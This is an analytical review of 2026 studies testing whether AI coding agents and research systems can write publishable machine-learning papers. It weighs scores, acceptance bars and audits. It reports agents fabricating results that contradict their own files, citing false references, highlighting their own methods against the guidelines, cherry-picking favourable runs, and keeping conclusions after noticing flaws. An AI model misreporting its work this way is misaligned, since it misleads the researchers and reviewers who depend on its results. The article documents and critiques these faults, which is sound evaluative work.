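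In one of the researchers' six case studies, an agent found something useful. "When Do Causal Discovery Algorithms Disagree?", also by Claude Code, is about programs that try to work out from data what causes what. These programs all rely on assumptions, and Claude Code tested whether it could detect when those assumptions fail. Checks on the distribution of the data worked better than checks on the causal structure, which did little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues call this a real insight.

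They were still not convinced by the paper. The results were weak, the settings in the files were chaotic, and some key ideas had no clear basis. Claude Code also sometimes highlighted its own method in the tables when it ranked third or lower, although the guidelines allowed bold only for the best value. SAR gave the paper 6.30 and scored no other paper higher, but the PR reviewers gave it 4.67.

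### Would better hardware have helped?

To test whether limited hardware explained the small experiments, the researchers had Codex repeat the eight GPU topics on NVIDIA's H100, a much faster chip than the A6000, with 80 GB of memory instead of 48 GB. Codex wrote three papers per topic, and the 24 papers had an average PR score of 4.26, compared with 4.50 on the original hardware. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "compute is not the bottleneck" and that the limit is the agent's ability to design experiments.

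The study is unclear about how much hardware Codex had. It gives the number of H100s as eight in two places and as one in another. Eight would have given Codex more than 13 times as much GPU memory as before, while one would have given it less than twice as much.

The A6000 topic scores in the study's hardware comparison also don't match its list of scores for individual papers. The last column below shows them recalculated from that list.

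| Topic | H100 | A6000, as compared | A6000, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for biology | 4.89 | 4.67 | 4.44 |
| Interpretability | 4.78 | 4.67 | 4.44 |
| Computer vision | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.44 |
| Natural language processing | 4.22 | 4.33 | 4.44 |
| Privacy | 4.22 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Supervised representation learning | 4.22 | 4.67 | 4.89 |
| Generative models | 3.78 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Datasets and benchmarks | 3.67 | 4.67 | 4.44 |
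| **Average** | **4.26** | **4.50** | **4.50** |

The eight scores in the middle column actually average 4.46, while the recalculated ones average 4.50. With the recalculated scores, privacy changes from a small gain to a loss, and Codex does worse on six of the eight topics instead of four. The overall result stays the same.

The drop could easily be due to chance, as the researchers say on their website. If we treat each topic as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.61 to +0.13. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, at least in PR scores. But PR's scale is coarse and may not register a moderately better experiment. Counting how many of the 24 new papers were underpowered would be a more direct test.

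The result also covers only Codex. If better hardware helps any of the agents finish their planned experiments, it would more likely help Kimi Code or Claude Code. Codex planned the fewest experiments, and its papers were underpowered about as often on CPU topics as on GPU topics. Kimi Code planned more than twice as many, and 22 of its 24 papers on GPU topics were underpowered.

The time budget also stayed the same. Faster chips let an agent fit more training into the same hours, but only if it plans to, and an agent that tends to run small pilot studies may just finish them sooner. More memory should at least prevent some of the crashes that the researchers suspect happened on GPU topics. So the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that better hardware alone didn't improve Codex's papers.

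Later evidence also suggests that the model matters a great deal. The AI company Prime Intellect had newer models compete in a "speedrun", in which agents look for better ways to train a model. It compared each model's best run at equal budgets, measured in hours, experiments or the amount of text the model produced. Claude Fable and Opus 5 led on all three measures, so their lead didn't come from a bigger budget. The comparison doesn't show how a bigger budget would have changed any one model's results.

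The same test is some evidence that newer models handle random variation more carefully. Prime Intellect had given the agents an estimate of how much results vary by chance, which turned out to be slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of relying on this estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that results change a little even with the same random seed, because GPUs don't always do a calculation in exactly the same way.

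## Does the evidence show that none of the papers would be accepted?

Zhang and colleagues' main conclusion is that none of the 117 papers "reaches the acceptance bar of a top-tier venue." Their evidence shows that most of the papers had wrong results, settings or references and shouldn't be accepted, but it doesn't show that a conference would have rejected every one. At least 31 papers passed the integrity checks, and only AI reviewers rated the quality of those papers individually.

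### Where is the bar?

How many papers pass depends on which of the study's scores and thresholds we use. The counts below come from its published scores and labels.

| Test | Papers that pass, out of 117 |
|---|---|
| SAR score above the average accepted human paper (5.59) | 35 |
| SAR review that the researchers labelled "accept" | 23 |
| SAR score of 6 or more | 12 |
| PR average of 6 or more | 1 |
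| PR average of 8 or more | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues also write in their introduction that "almost all" papers fell below the threshold under PR. They probably wrote "almost all" rather than "all" because of one paper by Claude Code, "Entropy-Guided Adaptive Token Merging for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers". Vision transformers are models that divide a picture into patches, called tokens, and token merging combines similar patches to save computing. The paper averaged exactly 6.00 under PR, the highest of all 117. That meets the threshold of 6 that the researchers use for SAR but falls well short of the 8 in the PR guidelines.

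Requiring an 8 is much stricter than ICLR's real standard. If the human ratings in the study's sample are roughly normal, about 75% of the accepted papers averaged at least 6, but only about 3% averaged at least 8. Arbuzov and colleagues found that 8s made up 7.8% of first-round ratings at ICLR 2025. Only 13% of papers averaged 6 or more in that round, and ICLR accepted about 32%, so more than half of the accepted papers must have initially averaged below 6.

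Many of them rose during the discussion with the authors, but the agents had no chance to reply after PR. The guidelines say a 6 should lead to a revision, but Zhang and colleagues don't report revising the token merging paper.

The PR reviewers also never came close to an average of 8. Their individual highest scores were 6, 6 and 8, so no paper could have averaged more than 6.67. Perhaps no paper deserved better, but without human papers for comparison, we don't know whether these reviewers would have given an 8 to a paper that ICLR accepted.

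### Who judged the papers?

The human judges were the researchers themselves. Two of them inspected each paper together after seeing the AI reviews, so there are no separate verdicts to show how often they would have disagreed. The researchers don't report hiding which agent wrote each paper, and they describe noticing the three "personas" during this inspection, so they probably knew.

This matters little for comparing a number with a file, but more for deciding whether a paper is good enough. Zhang and colleagues deliberately concentrated the inspection on integrity. They argue that integrity is objective and novelty is not, and that conferences warn reviewers against rejecting a paper only because it lacks novelty. These are good reasons to check integrity, but the check can only disqualify a paper, not determine whether an honest one is good.

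The inspection didn't cover the papers' contribution, which ICLR's reviewers weigh heavily. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) analysed reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that, of the marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, the contribution mark was by far the best predictor of a paper's overall rating. On their website, Zhang and colleagues describe the agents' methods and benchmarks as mostly incremental and their empirical studies as limited in depth, but they don't publish a human rating for each paper.

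Submitting some of the papers to a conference would have provided independent judges. ICLR's 2026 rules didn't forbid this, even for research produced entirely by a language model, as long as the authors disclosed the model's use and a person took responsibility. But the same rules treat fabricated data as an ethics violation, so the researchers couldn't properly have submitted papers whose results they knew to be false. Reviewing all 117 would also have taken more than 1,000 hours, at three reviews per paper and the three hours per review that Arbuzov and colleagues assume.

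The verdicts would also have been noisy. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that, on average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* criticises peer review as a test of AI-written papers partly for this reason.

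With so much chance involved, "none would be accepted" is a strong prediction. If each paper had only a 1% chance and the decisions were independent, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of the 117 got in (1 − 0.99^117). A paper with invented results might also get in, since ICLR's reviewers don't have to open the code. The claim that none of the papers deserved acceptance is much safer.

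A better test of that claim would mix the papers that passed the integrity checks with human submissions that had already been accepted or rejected. Reviewers from the relevant fields could then rate them all without knowing which were which.

### Which papers fail at any bar?

The best defence of the headline claim is that a paper with invented results or false references shouldn't be accepted, however well it scores. The researchers looked for these faults in each paper and its files.

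In 2026, ICLR also rejected papers for "hallucinated" references, which included real works cited with badly wrong details as well as works that don't exist. At least three people checked each paper that its software had flagged.

The study's counts show how many of the agents' papers this defence covers, but not how many papers had both faults, so some of the figures are ranges.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code | Total |
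|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings contradict the files | 28 | 5 | 39 | 72 |
| At least one false reference | 14 | 3 | 28 | 45 |
| **Either fault** | **28–39** | **5–8** | **39** | **72–86** |
| **Neither fault** | **0–11** | **31–34** | **0** | **31–45** |

The defence is strong for Kimi Code, whose papers all have at least one of these two faults, and for most of Claude Code's papers. It is weak for Codex, which wrote at least 31 papers with neither fault.

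Some of those papers were underpowered or left planned work undone. But at least 7 of Codex's 39 papers had none of the faults the inspectors counted, even if no paper had more than one kind (39 − 5 − 3 − 16 − 8 = 7). These papers may still be too modest for a top conference. No Codex paper averaged more than 5.33 under PR, and the researchers complain that all the agents tended to use old baselines. But the case against these papers rests on AI scores and a general impression, rather than on documented faults like those in Kimi Code's papers.

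False references are also a weaker reason for rejection than invented results, because papers that contain them are sometimes accepted. Goldman (2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*) reported that the startup GPTZero had found hallucinated citations in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. The conference's board replied that wrong references, which it said affected 1.1% of papers, don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

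The agents' rate was far higher, at 38%. But most of their errors were wrong authors or venues for real papers, and a person could correct those quickly. ICLR might have considered some of them too minor to justify rejecting a paper. Correcting an invented result takes more work because somebody has to run the experiment, and the real result may not support the paper.

### What do zero successes out of 117 tell us?

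Suppose the researchers are right that no paper reached the bar. The agents could still have a small chance of success and have been unlucky. If each paper independently has a probability p of reaching the bar, the chance that all n papers fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 2.5% for all 117 papers and 7.4% for a single agent's 39 papers. The second figure is more useful because the agents differed too much for a shared success rate to mean much. Even 7.4% is far below ICLR's 2025 acceptance rate of 32%. If the verdicts are right, bad luck can't explain why the agents did worse than people.

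But the papers weren't fully independent. Each agent used the same model and guidelines throughout, and its three trials on a topic sometimes produced nearly the same idea, as with the two "ShapleyPass" papers. If the three trials always succeeded or failed together, each agent would have only 13 independent results, and its upper bound would rise to 21%. The bound for all three agents together would be 7.4%. The dependence is probably much weaker than this, so the real bounds should be closer to the original ones.

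All 117 papers also had the same judges, which is a more serious problem. If the judges' standard was too strict, it was too strict for every paper, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that.

We can estimate how much this matters by imagining 117 ordinary human submissions to ICLR 2025. Assume that 32% of them belong to the accepted group, and that their human ratings follow the averages and spreads in the study's sample. At each bar, we would expect:

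| Bar | Share of human submissions that reach it | Expected number out of 117 | Agents' papers that reached it under PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 32% | 37 | 1 |
| 8 | about 1% | 1.3 | 0 |

If acceptance requires a score of 8, there is about a 28% chance that none of the 117 human papers would pass, so the fact that none of the agents' papers passed is weak evidence that they are worse than ordinary submissions. The result at a threshold of 6 is much stronger evidence, since 37 human papers should pass and only one of the agents' papers did. However, this comparison assumes that a 6 from the PR reviewers means the same as a 6 from people, which nobody has tested.

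### How far does the result extend?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limited them to three agents and that they tested only computer science. They also accept that other scaffolds or ways of judging the papers might give different results. They don't list the unclear threshold or the lack of independent human judges among the limitations. Their conclusion that "all current agents" fall well short covers many more systems than the three they tested.

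The scaffold also limits what the result shows about these three models. ResearchArena gave them little help and left them to check their own drafts. A stronger scaffold could block any draft with mismatched numbers or nonexistent references, without changing the model. Someone could also have an agent write many papers and keep only the best.

The study therefore gives a lower bound on what Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 can do. A more elaborate scaffold might do worse, but a user could then go back to the simple one. A model that fails with one scaffold might still succeed with another, and success with any scaffold would show that it is capable of the work.

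Better checks would probably help Kimi Code and Claude Code most, because their papers had the most false numbers and references. They would help Codex less, because its papers were much more reliable but needed stronger ideas or more ambitious experiments.

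## Do systems built specially for research do better?

Several research systems already include checks like these, and their builders report much better results than the Cornell study found. There is fairly good evidence that the checks remove invented numbers and references, although most of it comes from the builders. It is less clear whether the papers are better research, because the most successful system used newer models and started from questions that people had chosen.

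### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, is the best known of these systems. Its first version dates from 2024, and *Nature* published an account of the project in March 2026. The system has two modes.

In template mode, a person supplies a short working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The system proposes variations, scores each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches the literature and discards ideas that already exist. It then plans up to five experiments and edits the program to run them. If the program crashes, the system can try up to four times to repair it. It keeps notes on the results and writes the paper from those notes.

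In tree-search mode, the system writes its own program. It works in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. At each stage it generates many versions of the program, which form the branches of a tree. It marks versions that crash or produce misleading graphs as faulty and builds on the ones that work. A language model then picks the most promising version as the starting point for the next stage.

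*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes how the developers used this mode to write three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. People picked the most promising output at every stage but didn't edit it. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned.

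The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, about two of three typical submissions would get in, and the chance of at least one acceptance would be 97% (1 − 0.3³) if the decisions were independent. The system's one acceptance in three therefore shows that it can write a workshop paper, but not that it does so as reliably as people. The developers concluded that one paper was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier account, reports that their internal review gave one manuscript 3 out of 10 by workshop standards and 2 out of 10 by conference standards.

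Outside researchers Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) also tested the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran the first version on GPT-4o, a model that is now very old, and supplied a program for recommending films and two ideas for making the program use less energy. The system added ten ideas and classified all 12 as new, although several were well known. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

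*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist, the topics of eight prizewinning papers. AI reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 papers they reviewed, and none of the ten came from the second version of The AI Scientist. Human experts then read those ten and reported invented or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. That figure isn't comparable with the Cornell mismatch rates, because the experts judged only the manuscripts and knew that AI had written them. The systems also ran on older models, mostly GPT-4o and o3-mini.

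The tree search can itself lead to false results, because it produces many versions of a program and therefore many scores to choose from. In *ScientistOne* (2026), Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues re-ran the code behind 12 papers by the second version and reproduced the reported score in only five. In four of the seven failures, the model writing the paper had seen results from every stage and picked the most favourable one, which did not come from the final version of the program.

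Newer models probably matter more than the tree search. SAR gave three papers by the second version of the AI Scientist an average score of 2.5, while Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 with the Cornell study's much simpler scaffold. The AI Scientist's developers also found that its papers scored higher when it used more recent models, though their own AI reviewer did the scoring. Scores rose with the number of experiments too, so the search seems to help.

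### How ScientistTwo works

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far in *ScientistTwo*. Their system, from Google Cloud AI Research, starts with a "problem", which in their tests was a published paper. They used 107 papers: 38 from NeurIPS 2025, 5 from ICLR 2026 and 64 from ICML 2026, another leading machine learning conference. The ICML papers were all "spotlights", which the conference had singled out for special attention.

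People had therefore already chosen the question, found datasets and metrics for it, and shown that progress was possible. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which compares several research systems, also lists the problems, datasets and metrics as supplied by people. The Cornell agents started with only the name of a research area.

ScientistTwo then works through five steps:

1. One agent lists the weaknesses of the published method. Others propose ways to fix them, and the system ranks these ideas by novelty.
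2. The system re-runs the published method on part of the benchmark and tests its own ideas on the same part. It drops ideas that do much worse, tunes promising ones up to twice, and runs the successful ones on the full benchmark.
3. It tests two ideas per round for up to four rounds. One comes from the original list, and the other builds on earlier results.
4. It runs ablations on the best idea and removes parts that don't help.
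5. It writes the paper and sends it to an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer. If the score is below 8 out of 10, an agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms, for up to two rounds. Another agent can then send the idea back for one more improvement.

On a medical time-series problem, one of ScientistTwo's ideas beat the published method on five of six measures. The system rejected the idea because the ablations showed that the gain came mainly from general training techniques that had little to do with it. Some of the Cornell agents planned similar tests but never ran them.

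### Did ScientistTwo beat the human state of the art?

Nam and colleagues report that ScientistTwo improved on 86 of the 107 published methods (80%), by an average of 25.2%. The median gain was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average.

The comparison favours the new methods in two ways. First, the system tunes its own ideas but only re-runs the published method, which might also improve with more tuning. Second, the system picks its best idea by its results on the full benchmark and then reports those same results, which favours lucky ideas. If none of eight ideas is better than the published method but each has a 10% chance of looking better, the chance that at least one looks better is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸).

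The real risk may be lower, because many of the benchmarks include several datasets and an idea is less likely to score well by chance on all of them. A final test on data not used in the selection would correct for this kind of luck, but running the winning code again on the same benchmark wouldn't.

Nam and colleagues also had SAR score both sets of papers. The last figure in the second column is a weighted average of the three above it.

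| Source of the problem | Original papers | ScientistTwo's papers | Problems with an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 4 of 5 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 33 of 38 |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.1 | 5.7 | 49 of 64 |
| All | 5.8 | 5.7 | 86 of 107 |

They conclude that ScientistTwo's papers exceed the average accepted paper at ICLR and NeurIPS. But the leads are only 0.1 to 0.2 points, based on scores from a reviewer that barely separates accepted papers from rejected ones. The averages also leave out the 21 problems that ScientistTwo failed on. SAR would have accepted 94 of the 107 original papers (88%) and 62 of ScientistTwo's 86 (72%). If the 21 failures count as rejections, ScientistTwo's acceptance rate falls to 58%.

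ScientistTwo scored 5.7, only about a quarter of a point above Claude Code's average in the Cornell study, and each of its papers cost about $3,765. It also ran on newer models (Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash), which may account for the entire lead. Running the same models on the same 107 problems in a scaffold as simple as ResearchArena could test this.

The simulated peer review seems to have mainly raised the scores given by ScholarPeer, the reviewer that supplied the feedback. Over two rounds on the ICML problems, ScholarPeer's average score rose from 5.2 to 7.6, while SAR's rose only from 5.6 to 5.7. But the share of papers SAR would accept rose from 49% to 69%, so the extra experiments may have somewhat improved the papers themselves.

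Nam and colleagues also had nine experienced human reviewers compare 33 of the papers with the human originals, which is better evidence of quality than the AI scores. On a scale where 3 means a tie, the reviewers gave ScientistTwo 3.0 overall, 2.9 for its methods and 3.5 for its choice of baselines and benchmarks. But the 33 papers covered only NeurIPS problems that the system had succeeded on. Nam and colleagues don't report whether the reviewers worked outside Google or knew which paper was which. They also describe one paper as accepted under ICLR's review procedures, but the scores they give for it come from ScholarPeer and SAR, not from the conference.

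### Who audited ScientistTwo?

The Google team checked its own system with an audit that Meng and colleagues had designed for ScientistOne, an earlier system from the same part of Google. Several researchers worked on both systems. The audit tests whether the code reproduces the reported scores, whether it follows the rules of the task, whether the references exist, and whether the described method matches the code.

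Nam and colleagues applied it to the papers on ICML problems, before and after special agents had repaired any faults.

| Check | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reproduced | 50 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 papers |
| Task rules broken | 1 of 50 papers | 0 of 49 papers |
| References invented | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Method matches code | 39 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 papers |

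(The number of papers fell because the system discarded the one that broke the rules.)

The scores were already reproducible before any repairs, perhaps because the agents were told to write scripts that others could run. Only about 1% of references were invented at that point, while Google Research's *Science One Framework* reports rates of up to 21% for other systems. The repairs most improved the descriptions of methods, which had been wrong in 11 of the 50 papers. An agent corrected the text to match the code, which makes the papers accurate, but the system may not have tested the idea it started with.

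The repair agents targeted the same faults that the audit measures, so the perfect result after repairs shows only that a system can find and fix these faults when it looks for them. The result is not evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover, such as an unfair baseline.

Re-running a paper's code works best alongside checking that the code matches the method described, because re-running alone might not have revealed the invented results in Kimi Code's "DU-VPT".

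### Checks during the research

AutoResearch, an August 2026 system from EvoMap, checks results while the research is under way. (Karpathy's Auto-Research is a different tool.) It collects ideas from papers, code repositories and social media, and looks for reasons a method works that might also apply in another field. Three models propose ideas and three review them, and an idea needs at least two positive reviews to continue.

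When an experiment finishes, a separate agent judges it from the plan and the files, without seeing the reasoning of the agent that ran it. If the result doesn't fully pass, the system has to diagnose the problem, revise the experiment or run it again. A claim can become a conclusion only if saved evidence, such as a log, supports it. This addresses the problem Fei and colleagues found, where agents noticed a critical flaw but still reported their original conclusion.

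In a simple example from *AutoResearch*, the system had to multiply two large matrices in under 200 milliseconds, with run times varying by less than 20%. Its first program was fast enough, but the times varied too much. The system traced the variation to a timing error. It had measured total processor time instead of elapsed time. With the error fixed, the program took a steady 3.4 milliseconds.

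AutoResearch can also stop without reaching its target. On a task of classifying tweets about disasters, its score rose from 0.763 to 0.805 but levelled off below the target of 0.835. The system then stopped and kept the negative result, whereas every run in the Cornell study ended in a paper.

AutoResearch's main research result is on matching aerial and satellite pictures with written descriptions. Mean recall reflects how often the right match appears near the top of the search results. AutoResearch added three components one at a time, and mean recall rose from 32.84 to 33.89, then 34.04 and 34.69. Adding them separately shows where the gain came from, although the middle step of 0.15 could easily be chance. The figures don't show how the final method compares with the best published ones.

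The developers also audited the files that five systems produced on two tasks and counted confirmed problems, which they call issue events.

| System | Picture matching | Matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearch | 5 | 4 |
| R&D-Agent | 11 | 5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 15 | 7 |
| Agent Laboratory | 18 | 5 |
| The AI Scientist | 27 | 8 |

AutoResearch leads clearly on the first task but by only one event on the second. The counts don't show how serious each problem was, and the developers don't say whether all five systems used the same model.

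Builders' comparisons also tend to rank their own system first. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) reports a score of 0.596 for its fully automatic version and 0.419 for the second version of The AI Scientist. Nam and colleagues report SAR averages of 5.7 for ScientistTwo and 3.7 for AutoResearchClaw. Each team chose the test, so these rankings are weak evidence of which system is best.

In *ARIS*, Yang, Li and Li (2026) designed checks to catch what they call "plausible unsupported success", where a paper looks finished but its evidence doesn't support its claims. They recommend using a reviewer model from a different family than the author model, since related models may share blind spots. The reviewer inspects the evaluation code, then decides which claims the results support. A fresh reviewer then compares the numbers in the manuscript with the raw files. Yang and colleagues added these checks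 after users and their own debugging turned up misleading results. They report early experience with the system, but no controlled test of whether the checks reduced errors.

### Which faults remain?

The table compares the faults in the Cornell papers with the evidence from ScientistTwo, which has the most detailed audit.

| Fault | Cornell papers affected | ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|
| Results or settings contradict the files | 72 of 117 | None found in 49 papers after repairs |
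| False references | 45 of 117 | None found among 1,814 references |
| Underpowered experiments | 58 of 117 | Final tests use the original paper's full benchmark |
| Unfinished plans | 28 of 117 | Ablations are a required step, but there is no count of unfinished plans |
| Old baselines | No count | The original paper supplies a recent method to beat |

The first two rows are the best evidence that checking works. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhang and colleagues also counted real papers cited with the wrong authors as false references, and ScientistTwo's audit may not have. But even ScientistTwo's unrepaired papers had far fewer faults than those of Claude Code or Kimi Code.

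In the other three rows, ScientistTwo had help from people, because an accepted paper comes with suitable datasets and a strong recent baseline. The Cornell agents had to find these themselves. The results therefore don't show that ScientistTwo could design a convincing experiment from a topic alone.

None of the integrity checks tests whether a question is worth asking. According to the survey *AutoResearch AI*, current systems are less reliable at choosing important problems and recognising meaningful gains than at running experiments and drafting papers. The AutoResearch system generated about 2,584 ideas in one week, of which about 14 held up in experiments. These figures show how strictly it filters ideas, but not whether any of the 14 matters to other researchers. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that ScientistTwo mostly makes local refinements to existing methods and doesn't yet consistently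 reach the standard of spotlight papers.

Infinity Machine, an October 2026 system, had to find its own problem in mathematics, quantum information or theoretical computer science and improve on the best known result. In its first fully autonomous run, it tried to beat a record of 215. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that the system's audit found newer results that were already public. Without the audit, the system would have rediscovered one of them and claimed it as a new record. The run took 1 hour and 42 minutes, cost $9.86 and produced no new result.

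Nobody outside the two teams appears to have tested ScientistTwo or AutoResearch yet. The independent evaluations by Beel and colleagues and Gaddipati and colleagues cover only older systems, and they found far more faults than the builders of the newer systems report. Newer models and better checks probably explain much of that difference, but the builders also evaluated their own systems, which could explain much of it too.

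## How do AI agents compare with human researchers on the same problem?

In three tests from the second half of 2026, researchers compared agents with specific human papers, and the agents fell well short in all three. None of the three teams was testing its own product, unlike the builders of ScientistTwo and AutoResearch. Two of the tests, though, cover only one or two problems. The third covers 152 papers, but it measures how closely an agent's decisions resemble those of the human researchers, not how good the agent's decisions are.

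### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked that paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

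The study used two submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The "Personas" paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, examines whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits, each controlled by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The "TabPFN" paper, led from the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate. The alarm had to work without access to the right answers and exploit something specific to this type of model.

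Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, agent software that accepts models from different companies. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, further credit for GPUs, and access to the web. It could hand work to subagents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers, including SAR. The original authors gave the two papers these marks:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
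|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| **Overall (out of 6)** | **2 (reject)** | **1 (strong reject)** |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The two agents handled the engineering with little human help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, and fetched reviews by email. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but neither did.

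The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example". He confirmed from his own research that the signals it tested don't work, but the agent's experiments didn't justify ruling out all others. The agent then proposed an alarm that didn't use the model's internals. It reached an AUC of 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60, not much better than guessing, on data that had changed naturally.

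In the Personas paper, the agent chose five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a clear reason. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. David Africa, the reviewer, pointed out that this is potentially circular, since a model can learn cheerful words and little else. He did find it interesting that a model trained to imitate the style of a misbehaving model didn't start to misbehave.

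### Why the agents settled so early

Both agents started with hypotheses that the original authors found reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. The agents then rejected most of these hypotheses after quick tests on small, synthetic or hand-picked data. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours, when a first test gave basic positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, then never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, so rejecting ideas too quickly left them with their weakest ones.

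Kirgis and colleagues had seen this in trial runs, so they didn't let the agent start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient.

The agents' self-review was too lenient, though it never accepted a draft. Over about 15 rounds, it mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers the experts rejected outright. It also raised many of the experts' main objections, but in long lists that included minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. Both agents gave too much weight to SAR, which had recommended accepting early drafts. A stricter reviewer might have helped, but this test can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research, because they had no good paper to review.

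Both agents also stopped with most of their model credit unspent. The Personas agent had used just over a third and the TabPFN agent about 40%. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

### Is the scaffold to blame?

Cong Lu, who helped create The AI Scientist, said the agents had too few guardrails, according to *Nature*'s news report on the study, which Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) carries in Chinese. He thinks a more restrictive scaffold, like The AI Scientist's, would easily solve some of the problems. Kapoor replied that the team had tried to give the AI a fair chance and was still improving the scaffold.

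Lu is probably right about some of the faults. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review, but software can enforce a page limit or a minimum time for exploration. It is harder to see how a rule would make an agent choose convincing data or notice that a result isn't interesting.

OpenClaw also had a bug that crashed sessions with Anthropic's models. The team's fix restarted the agent with a short summary, so it lost some of its memory of the work with each crash. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the crashes affected the results. The run with fewer crashes scored a point higher, but this is weak evidence of an effect because there were only two runs, on different questions and with different reviewers.

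To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent improved on the earlier work by using a real dataset that had changed naturally, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. Its budgeting failed in the opposite way. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures. However, the team put less work into the Codex scaffold, so a carefully designed one might still do better.

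The reviewers are another weak point. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were also co-authors of the shadow evaluation. The study has no comparable scores for the human papers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for thinking it unlikely that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway progress, and that this could influence their research. They published the reviews so that others can check them, and the objections are specific enough for an expert to do so.

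Two failures in two attempts are also weak evidence of how often an agent would fail. The formula used earlier for the Cornell papers gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the success rate (1 − 0.05^(1/2)). The scores are more informative than the count, because 1 and 2 are both well below 4, the score for a borderline acceptance.

### Can an agent invent what people invented?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Instead of writing a paper, an agent had to find a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper by human researchers.

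In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and is trained only on a score for how well it did. SDPO also uses feedback about what went wrong, such as the error message from a program that crashed. The model processes its attempt again with the feedback included, which changes its predictions of each next word. Training then moves the model towards these better-informed predictions, so that next time it can make them without the feedback.

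Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. Fable 5 made no real improvement, while Sol made a small one, apparently by copying earlier methods. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain.

That figure doesn't account for how much slower Sol's method made training. Suppose the existing method scores 50 and SDPO scores 60. A method that reaches 53.5 has achieved 35% of the gain. But if each of its training steps takes twice as long, it will have done only half its training by the time SDPO finishes, and its score at that point might be 51.5, or 15% of the gain. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the parts of Sol's method that were within the scope of the task, it found that Sol had achieved 15% of the gain.

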